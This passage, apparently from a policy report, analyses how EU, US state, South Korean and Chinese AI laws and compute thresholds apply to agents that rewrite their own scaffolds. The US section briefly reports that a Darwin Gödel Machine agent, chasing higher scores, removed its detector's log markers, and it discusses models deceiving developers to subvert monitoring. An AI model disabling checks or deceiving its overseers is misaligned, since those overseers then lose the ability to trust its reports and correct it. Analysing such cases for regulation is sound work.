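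Neither the recital nor Article 3 defines "AI model" itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It found about twice as many definitions of AI systems as of AI models, and the model definitions were often vague. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system is the model plus everything around it.

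By this test, weights belong to the model, including the extra weights that *SIA* trained with LoRA. System prompts, stored memory and tools belong to the system. A filter that screens the model's outputs could be a model component if it has trained parameters of its own. This division is almost the same as the one Ren and colleagues draw between θ and Σ. Everything the Darwin Gödel Machine changed would belong to the system.

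This is a proposal, not law. The Commission says it interprets "model" broadly, and it treats all of a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Companies also make the distinction less clear when they sell a model, filters and a system prompt together under one name. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4. Still, it would be a stretch to call a new prompt or tool a new model. Sun and colleagues describe a competing proposal by Hacker and Holweg that counts a system prompt as a modification of the model, but an insubstantial one.

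### Why the law has two halves

The Commission's first draft of the Act, proposed in April 2021, dealt with systems and their uses. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that each system would have an intended purpose, which would determine how strict the rules were, and that the company that made the system would have the main responsibility. The draft also aimed at technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does without favouring one way of building it.

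OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of negotiations over the Act. ChatGPT had no single purpose, and other companies could build its underlying model into their own products. Lawmakers could have kept the Act's original design and held system makers responsible for whatever model they used. But system makers argued that they could not answer for risks in a model someone else had made, and model developers replied that the same was true of risks that arose only when someone else put the model to use. Some lawmakers also thought that certain risks came from the models themselves, however they were used. The EU institutions therefore added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models.

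The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute has the capabilities that make it a systemic-risk model. Meyers and colleagues call the use of compute thresholds a "significant shift away from technological neutrality". They argue that the thresholds may soon be poor indicators of risk, because developers can now get strong results from smaller models, for instance by training them on the outputs of larger ones. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project, and both have a commercial interest in how the EU regulates AI, although the views in the paper are the authors' own.

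The Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy but calls it "the most suitable approach at present". Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that industry wanted something measurable. The 10^25 figure creates only a presumption. A company can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the figure.

The criticism is stronger for scaffolds than for small models. A neutral law would treat two equally capable agents alike, but a threshold that counts only training compute treats them differently if one got its abilities from a long training run and the other from a better scaffold.

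### The two sets of duties

The rules for general-purpose models are in Chapter V of the Act. The rules for systems are spread over several other chapters.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The model's provider | The system's provider, and in some cases its deployer |
| What makes the rules stricter | The model's capabilities, with training compute as a first indicator | The system's purpose and use |
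| Main duties | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. For systemic-risk models, also evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack | Avoid prohibited uses and meet transparency rules. For high-risk uses, also manage risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight |
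| Who enforces them | The Commission, through its AI Office | Usually national authorities |
| Timing | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Main transparency rules since August 2026, high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents from model providers, obtain access to their models to evaluate them, and order providers to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

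National authorities usually supervise systems, but the EU added an exception in July 2026 when it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole oversight of a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both.

Neither set of rules is well suited to capability that comes from a scaffold. The model rules get stricter as capability rises but apply to the model, while the system rules cover the scaffold but depend mainly on what the system is used for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent to the rules that apply to them. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk. For an agent that writes, tests and deploys code, the only AI Act rules it lists are the transparency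 rules. If that coding agent doubled its benchmark score by rewriting its scaffold, its purpose would stay the same, and in most cases its legal category would too.

### Who has which duties

A company that makes both the model and the system has both sets of duties. If it sells a system containing its own model, the model also counts as being on the market under recital 97, so the company cannot avoid the model rules by selling only the finished agent. Teichmann (2026) notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that a large technology company may be model provider, system provider and deployer at the same time.

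The Act divides duties between two companies when one builds an agent on the other's model. The Commission's guidelines treat access through an API as one way of placing a model on the market, so the developer is the model's provider even if it never shares the weights. The company that builds and sells the agent is the system's provider. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the system as "two distinct regulatory objects".

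The model's developer must generally give the agent's maker enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. But Meyers and colleagues point out a gap after release. If a systemic-risk model causes a serious incident, its provider must report it to the authorities but has no specific duty to warn other companies that have built on the model.

The Act also reaches companies outside the EU. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American start-up, which builds it into an agent and sells the agent in France. Under the guidelines, the model enters the EU market together with the agent, and the developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out any distribution or use of the model in the EU, the start-up becomes the provider of both the model and the system. It would then have to document the training of a model that it did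 not train and may never have had a copy of, which could be very difficult.

### Agents are not a separate category

The Act does not mention agents as a separate category. In a published answer, the European Commission says that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it as a systemic-risk model. The Commission also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

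Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a definition as deliberate. A law that describes what systems do needs fewer updates when engineers change how they build them. But companies have had little help applying the law. As of early 2026, according to the same paper, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on systems whose behaviour changes as they run.

In April 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). That label adds few duties. According to Meyers and colleagues, authorities must evaluate a general-purpose system that people can use for a high-risk purpose, and its provider must cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on it.

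Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems, but point out that they are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. They also argue that the Act rests on assumptions that do not suit agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a well-defined role. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold is a particularly clear challenge to the assumption of stable risks.

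The Commission is probably right that its definitions cover agents, since it is hard to think of a self-rewriting agent that would not be an AI system. The Act can therefore probably apply to these agents, but it doesn't follow that it imposes any duty that matters when they improve.

### The three cases under the Act

**Case A** is the developer that uses self-rewriting agents internally. Its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes it is a systemic-risk model. If the developer also sells the model in the EU, it already has the full set of model duties. The internal agents may count as systems it has put into service, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use".

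The Act is less clear about developers that have released nothing. Recital 97 excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties.

**Case B**, the start-up that rents the model, is the clearest example of split duties. The developer is the model's provider and answers to the AI Office. The start-up is the system's provider and normally answers to a national authority, and customers who use the agent at work are deployers. The rewriting takes place in the start-up's part of the product, and the developer sees only some of the changes despite having the heavier safety duties. The start-up has mainly transparency duties unless its agent has a high-risk use.

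**Case C** is the group that downloads an open-weight model. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the model took 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well above the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model but below the 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk. The original developer is the provider. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions, it is exempt from most documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

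The group does not change the weights, so it does not become the provider of a new model. A company that built the agent for its own business would be a deployer, and probably also the system's provider. Hobbyists could run the same agent loop on the same model with few or no duties under the Act, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

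## Does rewriting a scaffold count towards the EU's training-compute thresholds?

Rewriting a scaffold probably does not count towards any of the EU's training-compute thresholds as long as the model's weights stay fixed. The European Commission's guidelines could be read differently for the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. But a scaffold search (proposing, testing and keeping changes to a scaffold) uses so little compute compared with training that counting it would seldom change whether a model crosses that threshold. The answer changes if a developer trains the model on what its agents have produced.

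### Three thresholds and two ways of counting

The Act contains only one of the three thresholds, the 10^25 FLOP in Article 51(2). The European Commission added the other two in its guidelines.

| Threshold | What follows above it | Compute that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video | Only compute that directly updates the parameters |
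| 10^25 FLOP | The Act presumes that the model is a systemic-risk model, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks | All compute that contributed to the model's capabilities |
| One third of the original model's training compute | The Commission normally treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model | As for 10^23 if the original is an ordinary model, as for 10^25 if it is a systemic-risk model |

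The 10^23 FLOP threshold is roughly what a developer would need for a one-billion-parameter model with a large training data set. The Commission checked it against eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The one-third threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because retraining a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than retraining a small one.

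An annex to the guidelines explains the two ways of counting training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, such as the forward and backward passes of a training run. A wider, cumulative count applies to systemic-risk models and is used to decide whether a model is one. This count comes from recital 111 of the Act, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning as examples.

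The European Commission derives a general rule from the recital: providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then lists examples of compute that they can leave out:

- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans"
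- generating synthetic data that is open to the public
- training a "parent" model whose outputs then help to train the model in question
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning

A scaffold search updates no parameters, so its compute is zero under the narrow count. It therefore doesn't count towards the 10^23 threshold, or towards the one-third threshold when the original model is an ordinary one, as in Case C. Whether it counts is open to argument only under the cumulative count.

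### Arguments for counting a scaffold search

The cumulative count already includes work that doesn't immediately change a model's weights. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, which, like a scaffold search, only involves running a model. The recital's list is also open-ended, because it is introduced by "such as". On this view, the purpose of the compute matters more than its immediate effect, and people run scaffold searches to get more out of a model.

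This argument depends mostly on the exemption for lessons learnt by humans. Suppose a research team spends a month testing prompts and uses the results to write a better one. Even if a better prompt counted as a gain for the model, the compute used for testing would not count, because it helped only by teaching people something. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents used logs of failed tasks to rewrite their own code, and no person had to learn anything. The Commission limited the exemption to human learning rather than exempting all exploratory work.

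The exemption for evaluations does not clearly fit either. A scaffold search involves a lot of testing, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine a child agent could attempt up to 200 benchmark tasks after a single rewrite. But the scores helped decide which agents would produce the next ones, so the tests were not purely diagnostic.

The European Commission has also acknowledged that scaffolds affect risk. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the guidelines, it says that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". This gives the argument only limited support, because the answer goes on to discuss the Commission's separate power to designate individual models and does not suggest adding scaffold compute to the total.

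### Arguments against

Article 51(2) covers the computation used to train a model, and editing a prompt is not training in the ordinary sense of the word. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot extend it. Everything that recital 111 and the annex expressly include also contributes to the weights, since developers train on the synthetic data and merge or build on earlier weights. A scaffold search produces code and prompts and leaves the weights unchanged.

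Recital 111 also concerns the capabilities of the model, and recital 97 treats a model as only one component of a system. The Darwin Gödel Machine used one Claude model to evolve a scaffold that raised the SWE-bench score of another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had played no part in the search, so if the search was training, it is hard to say which model it trained. Someone who favours counting the search could reply that nobody can measure a model's capabilities on such tasks without some scaffold, so they are never wholly separate from the scaffold's. That is a good reason to test models in strong scaffolds, but a weaker reason to call the search for a scaffold training.

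Timing is another obstacle, because recital 111 covers only compute used before deployment. In Cases B and C, the agents rewrite their scaffolds after the developer has released the model. The developer in Case A might run its search before release, so timing alone would not exclude it. The European Commission's guidelines go further than the recital. The Commission expects a provider below 10^25 FLOP to monitor its compute throughout the model's lifecycle, so a provider that continues to train a released model must keep counting. But this duty applies to training compute, so it doesn't by itself require providers to count compute spent on scaffolds.

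Counting scaffold searches would also be impractical. Lawmakers chose training compute partly because providers can estimate it in advance, and the Commission wants an estimate accurate to within 30% before the large pre-training run begins. No provider could forecast how much compute thousands of customers will use to improve their own agents, and in Case C the provider would never find out how much they had used.

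The arguments against counting scaffold rewrites are stronger. The annex does not mention scaffolds. The exemption for human lessons is one of several examples of what providers may leave out, so it does not imply that they must count everything else. The exemption also applies only to compute that makes the model more capable, and whether rewriting a scaffold does that is the point in dispute. The case for counting is better when a provider tunes a model and a scaffold together before release and sells them as one product, because the Commission interprets "model" broadly.

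### Case C in numbers

Even if the Commission counted scaffold searches, the group in Case C would stay well below the thresholds. Training its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose the group's scaffold search processes 100 billion tokens. That is a generous allowance, over a thousand times the 84 million or so that Hyperagents used for its paper-review and robot experiments. By the rule of thumb for inference, the search takes

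2 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 0.2% of the training compute.

| | Compute | Tokens the search would have to process |
|---|---|---|
| The example search | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 100 billion |
| One third of the original training compute | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 trillion |
| The amount still needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 26 trillion |

The middle row matches the 15 trillion tokens of training data because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes about two. Whatever the model's size, one third of its training compute is therefore enough to run it on as many tokens as its developer used to train it.

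A server with eight A100 chips, working at their rated speed, could process the 100 billion tokens in about nine weeks but would need about 47 years for the 26 trillion. A company with 1,000 of these chips could do the larger job in four or five months, but a university laboratory or a few hobbyists could not. The inference rule understates the compute needed for long prompts. If the true amount were ten times higher, the example search would still use only about 2% as much compute as training.

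The dispute matters more for a model just below the threshold. If training another 70-billion-parameter model used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a search of about 700 billion tokens would use up the remaining 10^23, and a large company might well run a search that size. But that gap is only 1% of the threshold, far less than the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in compute estimates. A provider that close to 10^25 would be wise to notify the Commission anyway.

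In Case A, it makes no difference whether the rewriting counts. The developer's model passed 10^25 FLOP before any agent began rewriting its scaffold, and the Act has no higher compute threshold.

The start-up in Case B rents a systemic-risk model, so the one-third test would use the cumulative count. If the start-up can neither learn nor estimate the original training compute, the guidelines instead set the threshold at one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. With a hypothetical model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token, the start-up would have to buy more than 8 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Even at $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $8 million, compared with about $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run.

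### When the runs become training data

Suppose the group in Case C trains its model on the logs of its agents' work. The training counts under both methods because it updates the weights. The compute that produced the logs counts only under the cumulative method, and only if the logs are private. This includes the compute used for discarded attempts. In a European Commission example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to get the 10.

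This can make a large difference to the total. In the earlier example, a developer's agents use an improved scaffold to solve half of 10,000 programming tasks. If each attempt processes 2.6 million tokens without caching, the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP on the 10,000 attempts. Each log is much shorter than 2.6 million tokens, because most of that total is history that the scaffold resends with every call. At 100,000 tokens per log, training once on the 5,000 successful logs takes about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The narrow count includes only this training compute. The cumulative count also includes the compute used on the attempts, which makes it about 18 times larger but still less than 0.1% of the model's original training compute.

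It is harder to say whether the scaffold search that preceded those runs should count too. The search contributed indirectly, by improving the agents that wrote the training data. Under the guidelines, discarded samples count, but failed experiments in generating data do not count if only people learned from them. A rejected agent in an automated search resembles both, because its logs may never reach the training set, yet a program used its score to choose what to try next. The Commission's general rule favours counting the search, because the compute contributed to the model's own capabilities. The case for counting it is much stronger than for a search that never leads to training.

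A developer that publishes its logs could leave the compute used to generate them out of its total. The Commission excludes compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public material. Few companies would give away valuable training data to lower their compute total, but a university laboratory might publish its logs anyway.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a parent model, leaves a larger gap. The European Commission confirms in its online answers about the Act that a provider need not count the compute used to train the parent model. Agents built on a parent model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP could produce millions of successful runs, and a developer could train a much smaller model on them. The smaller model's total would include the compute for producing the private runs and training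 on them, but not the compute for training the parent model. The smaller model might gain many of the scaffold's improvements and still stay below the threshold.

However, starting from existing weights does not reset the count. If the group in Case C fine-tunes its model, it must add the fine-tuning compute to the original 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and compare the total with the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### What the one-third threshold stands for

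A downstream modifier could become a provider without using a third of the original compute. The European Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats compute as only an indicator of such a change and says that each case needs its own assessment.

*SIA* shows how a modification could significantly change a model's capabilities without reaching the one-third compute indicator. Its developers trained a small set of extra weights, and their model's code for graphics chips then ran about twelve times faster. They almost certainly used far less than a third of the compute that OpenAI had used to train the original model. A gain on one narrow task may not be a significant change in the capabilities of a general-purpose model, but a similar gain in finding security flaws would be harder to dismiss.

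The European Commission seems to expect the compute threshold to decide most cases. In its answers about the guidelines, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. In the guidelines, it acknowledges that few current modifications may reach that level and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

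For scaffold changes, the wording of the test matters more than the number. If a new scaffold raises an agent's benchmark score from 20% to 50%, the agent has changed significantly, but the model has not changed. The guidelines treat building a model into a system as separate from modifying the model, but they do not define "modifying", and they describe fine-tuning as only one way of doing it. A regulator that wanted to cover scaffolds could more easily argue for it under the guidelines than under Article 51(2), which applies only to training, but it would still have to explain how someone can modify a model without changing any part of it.

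The consequences would depend on the original model. A firm that becomes the provider of an ordinary model by modifying it has to document only the modification. A start-up that became the provider of a systemic-risk model in this way would take on all the safety duties, a heavy burden for a firm without access to the weights.

When the original is an ordinary model and a modifier can neither learn nor estimate its training compute, the threshold drops to one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the group in Case C were in that position, a scaffold search of about 240 billion tokens would use that much compute. Under the cumulative count, but not the narrow one, the group could then appear to be a new provider without having changed the weights.

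### Proposals to change the 10^25 threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which is EU legislation it drafts under powers given in an existing law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's risks, also supported a revision.

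An external study for the Commission's research service later recommended regular reviews to keep the threshold up to date, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). Heim and Koessler had earlier advised regulators to update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures.

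The Commission has been slow to act on this. In April 2026 its online answers still gave the same three figures as the guidelines. That month, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, seems not to have changed the 10^25 threshold. The summary of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers delays to the high-risk rules, new prohibitions and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but no new compute threshold.

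A higher threshold would leave more self-improving agents outside the presumption of systemic risk. If it were 10^26 FLOP, the group in Case C would have to process about 670 trillion tokens to reach it, even if every token counted. Some models the Act now presumes to pose systemic risk would also fall below the threshold, however much a new scaffold could improve the agents built on them. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the Case C model from the start, even if nobody rewrote its scaffold. Neither change would make an agent's improvement itself trigger the presumption.

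A more useful option is Article 51(3), which lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute test when technology changes. The Act mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so. The law firm Linklaters points out in its commentary *Are we approaching the foothills of GenAI recursive self-improvement* that improvements of this kind are harder to evaluate than training compute. A benchmark that tested each model in a strong scaffold could still pick up some of what the FLOP count misses, at least for scaffolds the regulator knows about.

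That work does not appear to be close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of "de-prioritised" items.

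## Do compute thresholds outside the EU reach scaffold changes?

California, New York and South Korea all use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Rewriting a scaffold almost certainly adds nothing to the training-compute total under any of the three laws. A rewrite can still matter in California and New York once a developer is over the threshold, because both states require large developers to manage the risks of using their own models internally. China's 2026 agent policy classifies agents by sector and likely impact rather than by compute.

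### Who the American laws cover

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and then rewrote most of it. The amended act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*).

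The statutory texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, share their main definitions:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
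- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute.
- A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test affects only how much a frontier developer has to do. Every frontier developer must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of internal use.

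A company must train a model to qualify as a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models, including through an API, do not qualify. Such a firm stays outside both laws however much it improves its scaffold.

### Could "material modifications" include a scaffold?

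Both states count the compute for the original training run plus the compute for any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a cumulative count, so it does not reset with each new version.

Neither statute defines "other material modifications", and the phrase must cover something besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition of an AI model also gives some support to a broad reading. Both states define a model as an "engineered or machine-based system", and the rest of the wording is almost identical to the EU's definition of an AI *system*. Read literally, this could make a whole agent a "model", in which case a new scaffold would modify it. This argument is much harder to make under the EU's Act, which treats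 a model as one component of a system.

The rest of the wording suggests a narrower reading, in which the phrase covers only changes to the weights. The threshold depends on how much computing power a foundation model "was trained using", and the sentence about modifications explains how to calculate that amount. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and here both specific items change the weights. The phrase would still have a purpose, because it could cover, for example, merging the weights of two models or removing some weights to make a model smaller.

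Both statutes also distinguish a model from the software around it. Deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk uses a similar phrase. Those words would be odd if a model already included that software.

Even on the broad reading, the statutes would count the computing power used, not how much the system improved. An engineer who wrote a better scaffold by hand would add almost nothing to the total, while an automated search that found the same scaffold would add all the compute it used. Only modifications that "the developer applies" count, so a customer's changes would not add to the developer's total.

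### How much compute a search would add

The 100-billion-token search in Case C took 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.014% of the American threshold. The developer in Case A could run much larger searches. Suppose its model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token, so that running it takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The agents would have to process about 175 trillion tokens to add the 7 × 10^25 FLOP needed to reach the threshold.

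As in the EU, the legal question could change the outcome only for a model just below the threshold. If training had taken 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a search using 2.5 trillion tokens would make up the difference. A large developer might well use that many tokens to improve its agents over a year or so.

### What a scaffold change can set off

Once a developer is over the threshold, its compute total no longer matters, so a better scaffold is relevant only if it affects any of the developer's duties.

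A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

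The framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively internally. A scaffold change does not by itself require a new framework, and the developer only has to review its framework once a year. But if the developer tested its model in a simple scaffold and now uses it in a much better one, the old test may be a poor measure of the present risk. A developer that had committed in its framework to managing that risk would have a reason to test again.

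Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, must agree to any alternative.

This duty is the most likely to bring scaffold-only self-improvement to a regulator's attention. It applies to the use of a model, so an assessment can cover the tools and permissions the model has inside the company. But the developer decides what to assess and how, and its agents could go through many versions between summaries. Both states keep the summaries out of public records, so outsiders would not learn of the improvement from them.

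Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so changing a scaffold that is used only inside the company cannot trigger a report. Selling customers an agent with a much better scaffold might trigger one, if the change counted as a substantial modification of the model.

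The statutes largely let the company decide whether a scaffold change requires a new report. A large developer's framework must describe how it determines when a model has changed enough to need one. A company could include any scaffold change that sharply raised its agent's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. It would then have to follow that rule, and under the New York law it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Another company could limit its rule to changes in the weights, and the statutes don't clearly forbid that.

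A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. In both states the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An agent's behaviour might count as an incident, but an improvement to its scaffold does not. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A search for higher scores can lead an agent to disable a check, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed its detector's log markers. That experiment posed no evident catastrophic risk, so similar behaviour would not normally be reportable.

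Both statutes exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute. This exception would rarely help an agent's developer, because the model's output determines most of the agent's actions.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a scaffold change would not affect it.

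### South Korea's threshold for systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's compute threshold applies to AI systems rather than models. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute is "high-performance AI". Operators of such systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life cycle. Some English summaries wrongly give the threshold in operations per second.

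ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that a system must pass the compute threshold and also meet other criteria, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. When the law took effect, the government believed that no current model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Yet the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The additional criteria could explain this discrepancy, as could a lack of reliable figures on training compute.

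The reference to systems makes the case for counting a scaffold search a little stronger than in the EU. If the scaffold is part of the system, someone could argue that searching for a better one helps train the system. The word "cumulative" might also seem to support counting the search. But the decree still counts compute used for *training*, so the main objection from the EU applies here too.

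The wording could make more difference to who is covered and what they must do. An agent built on a rented model is arguably a system trained with 10^26 FLOP if the model inside it was. The start-up in Case B might then have safety duties that it would not have in California. The Korean ministry may not apply the rule this way, and the agent would still have to meet the other criteria.

Once a system qualifies, life-cycle duties are fairly well suited to scaffold changes. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that requires operators to identify, assess and reduce risks and to manage incidents. An operator could hardly do this properly if it ignored new tools its agent wrote for itself.

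The Act imposes separate duties for "high-impact" AI, a category based on the area of use and the risk to people's rights. These duties include human oversight, a user protection plan and documentation of safety measures. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system could fall under both sets of rules. A more capable scaffold would not make an agent high-impact unless it also led people to use the agent for something more sensitive. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington technology-policy think tank, criticises the Act's definition of an AI system as too broad and wants it limited to systems that create new governance problems. There is a good case that a self-rewriting agent would still fall within a narrower definition.

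### China's rules on agents

In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy called the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The policy defines agents as "intelligent systems" that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Most of those abilities depend on a scaffold as well as a model.

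The Opinions treat agents more or less strictly depending on their sector and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, information reporting, and platform and industry rules. An office agent that became much more capable by rewriting its scaffold would probably still be regulated lightly, as under the EU's rules for systems.

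The policy deals with parts of the scaffold directly, calling for stronger security around API calls and extension tools and for limits that keep an agent within what its user has authorised. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions as sources of risk, and a scaffold often determines both. An agent that gave itself a new tool could therefore raise a compliance question in China even if its weights and sector stayed the same.

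However, much of the document asks officials and companies to research, explore or improve things. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions that prepare for regulation. Later rules will have to specify whether an agent in a sensitive sector needs new tests after it rewrites its scaffold.

Other Chinese measures from 2026 also cover agents. A national standard from June gives agents digital identities so that they can connect to one another (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The May policy also proposes registration platforms where agents would declare their capabilities, though an agent that rewrites itself could soon make its declaration out of date. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a voluntary convention on agents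 that covers security and internal governance (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*).

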